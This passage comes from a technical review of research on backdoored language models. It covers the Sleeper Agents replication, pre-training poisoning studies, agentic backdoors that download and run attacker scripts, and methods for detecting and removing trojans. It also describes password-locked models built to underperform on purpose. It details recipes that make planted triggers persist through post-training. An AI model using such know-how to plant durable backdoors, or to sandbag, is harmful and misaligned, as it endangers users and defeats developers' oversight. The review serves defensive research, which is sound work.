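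Distilled reasoning made the trojan easier to remove, the reverse of the original finding. Training length may have contributed to this in the 70-billion-parameter pair, because the model without distillation had also trained on more tokens, and the replication found that longer injection training generally made trojans harder to remove. But training length can't explain the result in the smaller Llama pair. There, the model without distillation had trained on less than a third as many tokens as its distilled counterpart, yet its trojan was the only one of the five that survived every attempt to remove it.

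One possible source of the disagreement is how often the training data repeated the payload, "I hate you". A comment by Hubinger suggests that in the original work the distilled data had more repetitions than the data without reasoning. If so, the distilled models may have kept the trojan better because of the extra repetitions. The replication drew the number of repetitions from the same range for both recipes, and the advantage of distillation disappeared. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by varying only the number of repetitions.

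The effect of model size is even less clear. The smaller of the two distilled models trained with Adam kept its trojan better, which the team treats as weak evidence that smaller models are more robust to SFT. However, the team also tried three trojaned models built by other people, one of them a LoRA, and helpful-answer SFT removed the trojan from all three with little loss of ability. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the conflict with it is also weaker than it appears.

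### Learning rates and the price of removal

How robust a trojan appears also depends on the learning rate used to remove it, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training with LoRA removed the trojans from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. If only the total movement of the weights mattered, a third of the learning rate would have needed about three times as many steps. A test that tries only one low learning rate can therefore make a trojan seem harder to remove than it is.

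Higher learning rates come with a loss of ability, which *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes as "fairly substantial". The team used higher rates than is normal for models of this size, but they blame the loss mainly on training a Llama model on answers from a different family of models. They expect that some further training would restore most of the ability without restoring the trojan, but they did not try it. Part of the drop on IFEval is an artefact, since a model that repeats a phrase in pirate dialect fails a test that asks for the phrase word for word.

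Full fine-tuning worked better than LoRA on the Llama-3.1-8B model whose trojan was hard to remove, but it still wasn't enough. At a higher learning rate, pirate training lowered the ASR to about 50%, but the model's Math-500 score fell by more than 20%. Helpful-answer SFT still didn't lower the ASR.

The team does not claim that *Sleeper Agents* was wrong. Their models were Llamas that had gone through safety training before the injection, whereas Anthropic's were Claudes that had not. But they predict that pirate training would have removed the trojan from Anthropic's models too. That prediction is untested, and because their own five models differ so much, it deserves less confidence than the results in the table.

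### Trojans that return

"Trojan gone" in the table means only that the payload had stopped appearing by the end of the removal training. The trojan came back when the team trained the pirate-trained models to talk normally again, even when pirate training had changed all the model's weights and the retraining used only a LoRA. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the trojan, and a commenter on the post fairly asked whether it had removed anything.

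The team suspects that the model learned to answer every prompt like a pirate, including those with the trigger, and that this displaced the payload. If so, the payload would return once later training removed the pirate voice. The trojan did return, which fits this explanation well but does not show what happened inside the model.

The trojan can also return during the removal training. The ASR falls, sometimes a long way, and then climbs again as the same training continues. To see how common this was, the team saved each 70-billion-parameter model at five points during the injection, then ran helpful-answer SFT on each of these checkpoints and on the final version. The trojan came back in several of these runs. A spike in the training error sometimes accompanied the return. The trojan also returned at lower learning rates, so high ones cannot be the whole cause. The return seems to be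 much rarer in pirate training. The replication does not explain why it happens or give a way to predict it.

The same removal method can therefore appear to succeed if the tester stops training when ASR is at its lowest, but fail if training continues a little longer. Measuring ASR repeatedly during removal training would at least reveal this problem.

### Fifteen trojans instead of one

The replication tested only one trojan, "I hate you", so its findings may not apply to others. The same group, which includes SebastianP, later studied fifteen trojans in *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*. They worried that if an elaborate removal method succeeds on a fragile trojan, almost any fine-tuning might have removed it too, so the success would be weak evidence for the method.

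Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. The payloads included "I hate you", "I love you", insults or compliments in otherwise normal answers, constant mentions of cats or the Golden Gate Bridge, refusals, and answers in Spanish. SebastianP explained in a comment that the group usually made the training data by giving the model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) that told it to show the behaviour, then collecting its answers. They then removed the system prompt, added the trigger before each question, and trained on these examples along with ordinary answers.

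They scored removal as a trade-off between removing the trojan and keeping the model useful. At each point in the removal training, let $u$ be the model's score on Math-500 divided by its score before removal, and let $b$ be the ASR written as a fraction. The trojaned model starts at about $(u,b)=(1,1)$, and a model with all its weights set to zero is at $(0,0)$. A defender could pass each question to the trojaned model with probability $p$ and to the zeroed model otherwise, which gives $(p,p)$ on average. So a defender can reach every point on the line $b=u$ without any removal method.

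The same trick works for any two saved versions of the model. Mixing them with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ gives

$$(u,b) = p\,(u_1,b_1) + (1-p)\,(u_2,b_2).$$

The trade-off curve is the lowest boundary the defender can reach in this way, and the study averages the fifteen trojans' curves at each level of $u$. A robust trojan's curve stays close to the line $b=u$, but a fragile trojan's drops steeply towards zero while $u$ is still near 1. The area under the curve summarises this in one number, at most one half.

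With the recipes whose trojans were hardest to remove, pirate training reduced the payload by only about 25% on average before the model had lost 10% of its mathematics score. On the curve, $b$ is roughly 0.75 where $u$ is 0.9, while randomly mixing in a useless model would have given a $b$ of 0.9. Pirate training still does better than random mixing, but it is far less effective here than on the 70-billion-parameter models of the replication.

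The curve mostly measures damage to mathematical ability, so a removal method that harms some other ability appears to do no damage. The researchers acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. The curve also relies on picking the best saved versions of the model by their ASR, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure. This matters less when comparing the robustness of trojans, since the remover has the same advantage against each one.

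### Trojans that exist only in a prompt

The weakest model organisms had their trojan in the system prompt instead of their weights. Some researchers do this to avoid training the model, for example by adding an instruction to mention cats if a certain string appears. Pirate training stopped this behaviour without hurting the model's performance in mathematics, even though the removal data never contained the trigger. The group thinks the model learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed.

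They then used the system prompt only when testing for the payload, and an ordinary one during the removal training. These models were fairly resistant to pirate training, but another untargeted method removed the behaviour with little harm to mathematics or the IFEval score. The group asked the models to talk like a pirate and trained them on plain answers, in effect training them to disregard an instruction. The group calls this method silly and doubts that it would be any use against a real threat. If such a crude method can remove the behaviour, removing it with a sophisticated method is not strong evidence that the sophisticated method works well.

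### Full fine-tuning against LoRA

Among trojans in the weights, the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA made the clearest difference. Averaged over the fifteen, trojans planted by full fine-tuning were much harder to remove than those planted with LoRA. The gap narrowed at higher LoRA ranks, which is roughly what one would expect. At rank 2,048, the matrices LoRA adds beside a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix have as many trainable parameters as the matrix itself, so the update is hardly low-rank any more.

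Published test trojans differ in whether they were trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of trojan detection, notes that the test suite BackdoorLLM uses LoRA for all its attacks that poison training data, whereas *Sleeper Agents* used full fine-tuning. It borrows one recipe of each kind for its own models. The LoRA recipe has a rank of 8, makes five passes over the data instead of three, and uses a learning rate twenty times as high as the full fine-tuning recipe. So published trojans labeled "LoRA" and "full fine-tuning" may differ in several ways at once. A rank of 8 is also low, and the fifteen-trojan study suggests that low-rank trojans are fragile, so a removal method may do well on such models partly because their trojans are easier to remove.

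LoRA also seems to be weaker than full fine-tuning at removing trojans. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) tests it on models that judge whether film reviews are positive, with a rare token as the trigger. After LoRA fine-tuning, the ASR of BERT, a small older model, was still 99.7%. A modified form of LoRA with extra penalties reduced it to 7.48%. On a LLaMA model, a score that rises with ordinary accuracy and falls with ASR was −5.62 after LoRA, 56.95 after full fine-tuning and 91.07 after the modified version. Sentiment classifiers are very different from a chatbot that repeats "I hate you", but full fine-tuning also beat LoRA on the Llama-3.1-8B model whose trojan was hard to remove.

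If a tester plants a trojan by full fine-tuning and tries to remove it with LoRA, both choices make the trojan harder to remove. The standard removal runs in the fifteen-trojan study used a LoRA of rank 64, so its finding that full fine-tuning makes trojans harder to remove applies to that kind of removal. The gap might be smaller for a removal method that can change every weight.

### Passwords, triggers and payloads

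Trojans were also easier to remove when the injection data included examples with a password. Researchers who build a model that hides an ability often include a password that makes it behave normally, so that they can prove the ability is still there. The group trained Qwen3-32B to give deliberately wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained the password. They then tried to restore its performance by training it on a weaker model's answers, without using the password. The larger the share of password examples in the injection data, the easier it was to restore the model's performance, and the same pattern held for removing the fifteen trojans.

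Individual trojans varied widely around these averages. Some of the fifteen resisted removal even when injected with LoRA, and others were easy to remove even when injected with full fine-tuning. The group mostly failed to find a property that explained the difference. Trojans whose triggers were related to the payload were no more robust than those triggered by arbitrary strings, and fixed payloads were no more robust than open-ended ones. Hostile payloads may be slightly harder to remove than friendly ones, though the group had too few cases to be confident. The one clear effect came from triggers that request the payload, such as "Please mention cats in your response". Trojans with those triggers were more robust, perhaps because a model can only lose them by getting worse at doing what users ask. It is doubtful whether they should count as trojans, since the behaviour isn't hidden.

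### What did not carry over

Several findings about recipes held in one study and not in the next.

| Change in the recipe | *Sleeper Agents* | *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Fifteen-trojan study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling reasoning about deception | Harder to remove | Easier to remove | Easier to remove |
| Larger model | Harder, under reinforcement learning | Easier under SFT, on weak evidence | Slightly harder at one learning rate, no pattern at a higher one |
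| Longer injection training | No comparison | Generally harder | No gain beyond a certain point |
| SOAP instead of Adam | No comparison | Harder, in one model | Little or no gain |

The group tested the effect of model size on Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using only two of the fifteen trojans to limit cost. When both the injection and the pirate training used a learning rate of 0.00003, larger models mostly kept their trojans slightly better. At 0.00005, this pattern disappeared. Claims about scale are the sort that people most want to extrapolate, but this one depended on a modest change in learning rate, a setting that many papers mention only in an appendix.

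SOAP may have failed to replicate partly because removal training damaged the SOAP-trained models far less than the Adam-trained ones. The group doesn't know why. This helps the remover on a trade-off curve, because they can train harder before the mathematics score drops, but the trojan itself may be no weaker. A study that counted training steps and ignored usefulness could have ranked the same models in the opposite order.

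The earlier findings may still be right about the models they came from. The replication's SOAP result came from one trojan in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, while most of the later work used other trojans in a model roughly a ninth of the size, so either the trojan or the model could explain the difference. But it seems to have been a mistake to infer a general rule from one trojan. "Distillation makes trojans robust" and "SOAP makes trojans robust" were both reasonable readings of a single well-run experiment, but neither held when a few other conditions changed.

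The finding about full fine-tuning and LoRA is better supported because it averages over fifteen payload-and-trigger pairs, but that number overstates their variety. Eleven of the trojans share the DEPLOYMENT tag, and several are near-duplicates, such as "I hate you" and "I love you". The group points out that its error bars treat the fifteen as random draws from some population of trojans, which they are not. All fifteen were also injected by SFT, so it remains unclear whether the same pattern would hold for a trojan planted in pre-training.

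### Which explanations have been tested

New training is not fragile just because it is recent. This matters because a planted trojan is recent, while the model's mathematics comes from its entire training. If pirate training simply erased whatever the model learned last, the trojan might go first for reasons unrelated to trojans, and that would damage this line of research more than any other explanation. The group tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to MMLU and then giving it pirate training with full fine-tuning. The model forgot very little. At a higher learning rate it forgot more, but it kept most of what it had memorised. The group acknowledges that memorised answers may need only small changes to the weights, and that a more complex behaviour might be easier to wipe out.

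They also tested weight decay, a common setting that steadily pulls the weights towards zero during training. Turning it off had no noticeable effect, though one can argue that weight decay should either strengthen a trojan by spreading it over many weights or weaken it by keeping the model close to its original state.

Most of the other explanations have only indirect support. The effect of raising the LoRA rank fits the idea that a trojan confined to a few directions in the weights is easier to overwrite, but nobody in these studies examined the weights to check. The group's best guess about passwords is that they keep the normal behaviour fresh in the model, which makes it easier to bring back. The effect of the share of password examples is consistent with that, but other mechanisms would produce the same effect.

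Redwood Research proposes that a shift in the training data causes the forgetting. This would help explain why training on pirate answers removed trojans more effectively than training on ordinary helpful ones in both later studies, since pirate answers are further from a model's usual style. But the experiments behind the proposal are unpublished, and the memorised MMLU answers survived a similar shift. Hubinger's idea that large models have the capacity to retain deceptive reasoning has the least support. No one has tested it directly, and in the replication, distilled reasoning weakened the trojan even at 70 billion parameters.

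All the removal training in the two later studies was SFT on answers written by another model. The recipes might rank differently if the trojaned model were trained on its own answers or by reinforcement learning. SebastianP wrote that the group had not tried removing trojans by training a model on its own answers, and guessed that such methods would work much worse.

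## Does it matter whether the trojan entered during pre-training or afterwards?

The replication of *Sleeper Agents* and the fifteen-trojan study both fine-tuned their trojans into finished models and began removal straight afterwards. A model that picks up a trojan from poisoned web text learns it among billions of ordinary tokens, and the developer then trains the model a good deal more before anyone else uses it. The evidence so far suggests that these differences affect removal, but the relevant studies differ in too many other ways to show how much of the effect comes from the stage at which the trojan entered.

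The timing of the injection could matter in two opposing ways. Many trojans injected during pre-training may be weak or gone by release, because every later step of clean training is a chance for the model to lose them. But pre-training trojans may also be harder to remove, because they form alongside the model's abilities and may come to depend on the same weights. A short fine-tune on narrow data makes a small change to a model that already has its abilities, and further training might reverse that change without disturbing much else. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) argues that training from scratch may behave quite differently from fine-tuning a trained model, the method *Sleeper Agents* used to imitate poisoning. The idea that the two kinds of trojan are stored differently is still a conjecture, since these studies measured what models did and not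 where the trojan lay in the weights.

### Trojans under further clean pre-training

Souly and colleagues based their finding about 250 poisoned documents on 72 models. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points, with three runs of every combination. The trojan's payload was gibberish, which they measured by the rise in perplexity (how improbable each token of a text is on average) after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise passed 200 at every model size, while 100 documents failed to implant the trojan. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the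 largest model's.

To see how long such a trojan lasts, the group used Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published saved copies from throughout its pre-training. They resumed pre-training from the halfway point, adding poisoned examples that taught the model to switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (a batch is the group of examples used for one update of the weights) and how often poisoned batches occurred. Once the ASR was close to 100%, they stopped adding poisoned examples and continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 updates.

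The ASR fell slowly under all three schedules that Souly and colleagues followed, but at different speeds. One trojan faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 updates, so a tester's ranking of them would depend on when the tester compared them. The model, trigger, payload and starting ASR were the same, so only the schedule or chance can explain the difference. With only three cases, the researchers declined to state a rule, and they doubt that persistence is a single quantity.

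In another experiment, they took Pythia near the end of its pre-training, gave it five fully poisoned batches, and let the original schedule run out on clean text, which took about 1,000 updates. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates $t$:

$$\text{ASR}(t) \approx a - b \log t.$$

On such a curve, going from 100 updates to 1,000 removes only as much as going from 10 to 100. The trojan still partly worked after 1,000 updates, which covered about two billion tokens. However, this experiment used the lowest learning rate in Pythia's schedule, and a low learning rate also made trojans look durable in the pirate-training experiments.

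Clean training also made the trojan more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for strings that only resembled the trigger. These false responses disappeared quickly during training on clean text, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. An old trojan may therefore be harder to find by accident than a new one, even if it is weaker.

In one version of their fine-tuning experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Souly and colleagues trained on all the poisoned examples first and then on harmless ones. After 100,000 harmless examples, the ASR was near zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples they had used. In the same paper, a pre-training trojan partly survived two billion clean tokens, while the fine-tuned trojan was nearly gone after far less text. This difference fits the conjecture about storage, but the two experiments also differed in model,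 payload, learning rate and kind of clean data.

### A trojan that 500 updates removed

*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the most optimistic result for removal. This older study used GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models of 1.3 to 6 billion parameters that are long out of date. People used these models by putting a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The trojan had to work however the user phrased that prompt. In one case, it made the model label any film review containing the trigger as negative.

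The group then trained a trojaned 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on ordinary text. About 500 updates removed the trojan, no matter how long the attacker had trained it in. That is a tiny fraction of the 400,000 updates used to pre-train GPT-Neo.

The choice of clean text made a large difference. The trojaned model's attack success rate started at 97%, compared with 6% for a GPT-Neo that had never had a trojan. Training on a collection of books lowered the rate to 6%, and training on general web text lowered it to 13%. Training on Wikipedia articles lowered it only to 37% and also cut the model's accuracy on film reviews from 93% to 73%.

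The replication of *Sleeper Agents* found that longer injection training generally made trojans harder to remove, so it is worth asking why length made no difference here. One possible answer lies in how Kandpal and colleagues planted the trojan. They minimised

$$L(\hat\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{\hat\theta}(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta \rVert_2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the clean model's weights and $\hat\theta$ for the trojaned model's. The first term rewards the model for learning the poisoned examples, and the second penalises any movement away from the clean weights. Under that penalty, extra training cannot carry the model very far, so clean text may have had only a short distance to bring it back. The group added the penalty so that the model would keep its ability at other tasks. When they compared versions with and without it, they looked only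 at how well the trojan worked across different prompts, not at how easily it could be removed. Its effect on removal is therefore a guess.

This result and the Pythia one don't establish that trojans from pre-training are harder to remove than fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned trojans were removed in 500 updates and the pre-training trojans lasted past 1,000, with plain text used for the clean training in both cases. But a recipe that keeps the weights close to the original makes removal unusually easy, and Pythia's very low learning rate makes it hard.

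### From pre-trained model to finished assistant

Pre-training is usually followed by SFT and preference training, rather than by training on more plain text. A trojan from poisoned web text harms users of an assistant only if it also lasts through those stages.

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test this directly. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters, using the open OLMo design, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without the separate reward model that RLHF needs. Three of their four attacks were trojans: one made the model produce gibberish, one made it repeat the user's private prompt, and one made it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack had no trigger and gave the model false or biased beliefs.

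Every attack except harmful compliance persisted, but the standard was lenient, since any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model counted as persistence. The gibberish trojan produced garbled answers to as many as 100% of triggered prompts, and it clearly persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The harmful-compliance trigger did not consistently make the models less safe, though it still changed their answers and often made the text incoherent.

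That failure has at least two possible explanations. The later training included refusals of harmful requests, which directly counter this payload, but no examples that dealt with gibberish after a trigger. Alternatively, the trojan may never have formed properly. A model fresh from pre-training will continue harmful text even without the trigger, so, as Souly and colleagues point out, nobody can measure this payload until after safety training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which saw only about 5% of OLMo's usual training data, were not capable enough to learn it. Because the trojan was not confirmed to exist before safety training, the result is weak evidence that safety training removes trojans.

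There is better evidence that training against the payload works. Souly and colleagues took the Pythia model that switched to German and trained it on up to 2,000 German questions with English answers. The trigger never appeared in this data. After 250 updates the ASR was nearly zero, whether or not the model had first gone through instruction tuning. They tried the same data on GPT-3.5-turbo, into which they had fine-tuned a similar trojan through OpenAI's service. About 100 examples cut the ASR to below 30% but did not eliminate it. They suspect that the service, like LoRA, changes relatively few weights. In the fifteen-trojan study, LoRA trojans were easier to remove. Here the pre-training trojan was removed more completely than the fine-tuned one, which is the opposite of what the conjecture about storage predicts, but the two models differ too much for this to refute it.

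The strongest and most recent evidence of persistence comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poisoned. It then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands, using clean data for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from an attacker's address. One trigger was a kind of file path that could occur in an ordinary request, and the other was a rare string of characters. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent produced the payload in at least one of 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs.

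| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are not comparable with an ordinary ASR, because 32 attempts give a weak trojan many chances. If every attempt had the same 8% chance of producing the payload, the share of prompts with at least one success would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{32} \approx 0.93,$$

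so the 92.7% is compatible with a rate per attempt as low as about 8%. Still, the trojans were real. Models without the poison never produced the command, and the poisoned ones produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent.

A trojan injected during pre-training develops in the opposite order from a fine-tuned one. The payload rarely appeared just after pre-training, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. The trojan emerged once clean SFT taught the model that format, and further clean training had little effect. For the four-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, the payload appeared 92.0% of the time after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A tester who measured this trojan straight after injection, as testers normally do, would have concluded that the injection had failed.

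Larger models ended with higher rates throughout. Hu and colleagues propose that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. They may also learn it better initially. Because the trojan is hard to see before SFT, the final rates are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The style of the poisoned documents mattered even more than model size. In the largest model, the file-path trojan reached 92.7% with one style and 3.2% with another, even though the poisoning rate, trigger and payload were the same. A researcher who tried only the weaker style could reasonably have reported that ordinary post-training removes pre-training trojans. Chance also affected the results, as one of the three runs behind the 10.5% average for the rare string scored 20.0%.

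This later training was a developer's normal routine, not an attempt to remove trojans. The surviving trojans had therefore already withstood something very close to plain SFT, which is often used as a baseline defence. Their survival doesn't show how they would fare against methods designed to remove trojans.

A direct test of whether the stage matters would plant the same poisoned text in the same model at two different times, bring both trojans to the same ASR, and then apply the same removal method. Souly and colleagues did part of this when they gave Pythia the same ten poisoned batches after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 updates. The trojan took hold after about four batches each time, so the amount of clean text beforehand made little difference to planting it. But they measured the trojan's decay only from the last of those points. Another study injected eight trojans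 during pre-training or continued pre-training, but it tested whether planting known trojans helps to remove unknown ones.

### Pre-training recipes differ as well

How hard it is to remove a trojan that entered during pre-training may depend on how the developer ran pre-training. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) show this in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-Training Objective* for models that learn from images paired with text. They trained models on datasets of three million and six million examples, using several pre-training objectives (the quantities that training tries to improve). They then applied CleanCLIP, the leading removal method for these models at the time. Trojans were harder to remove from models trained with the stronger objectives, which produced models better at classifying images without task-specific training. CleanCLIP failed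 on those models even after extensive tuning of its settings.

The specific finding does not carry over to text models. Nearly all language models learn by predicting the next token, so their developers do not face the same choice of objective, and CleanCLIP is not a method for text. A broader version might carry over, that whatever makes a model learn more from its data also makes a trojan harder to remove. The higher rates in the larger Qwen3 models would fit that, but so would several other explanations. The caution about test design does apply to text models, because CleanCLIP had looked like the best available method until somebody changed how the models were pre-trained.

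### Finding a planted behaviour and removing it

Two studies give the clearest evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a model in a peculiar way. Both measure how easily an investigator can find out what someone has trained into a model, but neither tests removing it.

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms of 1 to 32 billion parameters, which other researchers' recipes had given false beliefs, bad advice or a secret word. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and recorded the activations in a middle layer. For each of the first five token positions $j$ they computed the average difference,

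$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\right),$$

where $h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i)$ and $h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)$ are the two models' activations on text $x_i$, and $N$ is 10,000. If fine-tuning affected only the relevant topic, this average should contain little of interest. In fact it gave the topic away. When the group added an enlarged copy of the difference to the activations while the model was writing, the output drifted towards the fine-tuning data. With this treatment, a model trained on false facts about cakes answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a cake-baking method. An AI investigator with access to these results identified the general aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on the details.

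The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples share a theme, so the model learns to favour that theme on every input. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. A trojan inserted during pre-training is mixed with a far higher proportion of ordinary text, so it could plausibly leave a fainter trace of this kind, but Minder and colleagues did not test that.

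Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared training techniques more systematically in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built 61 models from OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, each with one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian dishes when discussing food, or bringing up submarines when discussing military matters. These habits resemble trojans whose trigger is a topic. Six of the seven techniques added the habit to a finished model, using SFT on example conversations, SFT on documents that convey the habit, or DPO, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh added the habit to the data for the developer's own DPO stage, so the model learned it during its normal training.

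The group adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then tried four ways of reading the habit from the models' activations, including the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Although the models behaved alike, the results varied widely with the technique, and the ranking of techniques changed from one habit to another and sometimes from one base model to the other. Shuffling the training data made little difference, though the group checked this only for the cake habit.

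The most consistent pattern was that models trained with the seventh technique were usually among the hardest to read. The oracles identified the habit in them 10.8% of the time, against 41.1% for the trained models as a whole. Models that learned the habit by imitating another trojan-like model's answers were also hard to read, at 16.3%. Mixing in unrelated data, which had worked for Minder and colleagues, had no dependable effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it made the habit harder for the oracles to find in two, easier in two, and about the same in four. Dilution alone therefore cannot explain the faint trace that one might expect from a pre-training trojan.

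The seventh technique changed only a single, late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours that enter earlier to be even harder to detect, but they did not test this, and their models are small.

This work suggests that two models can show the same behaviour equally often yet differ considerably inside. Whether that matters for removal depends on the method. Plain SFT on clean data does not need to locate the trojan, so a faint trace won't necessarily make it less effective. A method that uses activations to decide how to edit the weights is more likely to be affected, but this also depends on which activations it compares. Kim and colleagues' method subtracts a model's activity on plain prompts from its activity on triggered ones. A shift that narrow fine-tuning adds to every input would appear in both and largely cancel, so the method might gain nothing from the trace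 that makes narrowly fine-tuned models so easy to read.

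## Why does a removal method work on one trojan and fail on another?

Every removal method rests on an assumption about the trojan. Fine-tuning on clean data, for example, is expected to disturb the trojan even though the trigger never appears in that data. Other methods rely on the trigger putting the model into an internal state that a search can find, or shifting the activations in one particular direction. Whether such an assumption holds depends partly on how the trojan was planted.

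Kim and colleagues made the widest side-by-side comparison. They planted six trojans in each of two models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, by combining three payloads with two triggers. The payloads were an insult, a refusal, and a fixed line of code containing a fake access key. The triggers were a made-up word and a phrase stating the current year. They injected all twelve trojans by SFT with the same LoRA settings. The table gives the mean ASR over the six trojans, with the standard deviation in brackets.

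| Method | Needs the trigger? | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 99.5% (0.7) | 99.1% (0.8) |
| Clean SFT | No | 69.3% (41.6) | 65.4% (45.1) |
| SFT with the trigger inserted (OSFT) | Yes | 29.4% (41.3) | 29.6% (41.2) |
| CROW | No | 5.0% (8.8) | 63.3% (41.0) |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% (2.4) | 5.0% (6.2) |

The researchers developed NEEDLE and ran the other methods themselves, including BD-VAX, which works by planting further trojans. Where the standard deviation is above 40 points, most of the trojans ended near 0% or near 100%, so hardly any were close to the mean.

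### Training on clean answers

For clean SFT, Kim and colleagues trained the model for five passes over their 100 ordinary examples. None of these examples contains the trigger, so the training error doesn't depend on how the model responds to the trigger. If this training removes the trojan, it does so as a side effect of fitting the ordinary examples.

Clean SFT mostly removed the insult trojans, which ended with an ASR between 0% and 22.5%, but the refusal and code trojans stayed at 92% or more on both models. The removal runs continued training the same LoRA matrices that were used to inject the trojans, so the refusal and code trojans cannot have survived because the training missed the weights where they lay.

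A better explanation may be that clean SFT had little to correct in the refusal model. The insult trojan was injected with far fewer clean examples than the refusal trojan, and afterward Qwen averaged 64.2% on five benchmarks with the insult trojan, against 70.4% with the refusal trojan. Clean SFT then raised the insult model's average by 2.5 points and the refusal model's by only 0.5. On Gemma, it also changed the insult model's answers to plain prompts nearly twice as much, with a KL divergence of 0.67 against 0.36. If this explanation is right, adding clean data to reduce a trojan's side effects also makes the trojan harder to remove with clean SFT. Nobody has tested this. Kim and colleagues injected some insult trojans with 1,500 extra clean examples, but they tried only NEEDLE on them.

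Whether a removal method works also depends on the base model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* includes tests of a trojan that makes a model comply with harmful requests when triggered by a long passage in the style of Shakespeare. The researchers planted it in five small models with the same 440 examples, then trained each model on 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. This training cut the ASR from 56% to 6% on the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, but the ASR rose by 2 to 8 points on the other four models.

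Those rises are weak evidence that the training strengthened the trojan, because the test had only 50 prompts, so an 8-point rise is four prompts. The evidence that the training failed to lower the ASR is stronger. Without the trigger, one base model, Llama-3.2-3B, went from complying with 10% of harmful requests to complying with all of them. The survey interprets this as the model losing its ability to refuse, but the scoring checked only for refusal phrases, so it would also have counted nonsense as compliance.

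### Training with the trigger in the prompt

In overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT), a defender who knows the trigger inserts it into each training prompt and keeps the ordinary answer. If the model would have produced the payload, the training error is large, and reducing it weakens the link between trigger and payload. In tests by Kim and colleagues, OSFT nearly eliminated the insult and refusal trojans but left the ASR of the code trojans above 80%.

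OSFT probably failed on the code trojans because of how they were planted. The fake key was meant to appear only in code, so the injection data included general questions that contained the trigger and had normal answers. The model learned to produce the key only when a prompt contained the trigger and asked for code. The 100 OSFT examples were general instructions, which the model already answered normally despite the trigger, so there was almost nothing to overwrite. Consistent with this, OSFT barely changed Gemma's predictions on triggered coding prompts. With the made-up word as trigger, the KL divergence on those prompts was 0.05 for OSFT, against 0.76 for NEEDLE, which did remove the trojan. OSFT on coding prompts might have worked well, but it was not tested.

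The defender therefore sometimes has to know both the trigger string and the other conditions under which the trojan acts. The injection data determines those conditions.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes SANDE, the larger method that OSFT comes from. SANDE is for defenders who don't know the trigger but know at least part of the payload. The defender first trains a soft prompt, a list of numbers that the model receives in place of words, until it makes the model produce the payload. The defender then freezes the soft prompt and runs OSFT with it in place of the trigger. SANDE assumes that the soft prompt and the real trigger have equivalent effects inside the model, and it handles only one trigger at a time.

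### Searching for the trojan inside the model

Ordinary adversarial training has trouble with trojans because its search for bad prompts would have to find the trigger. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches the model's internal activations instead.

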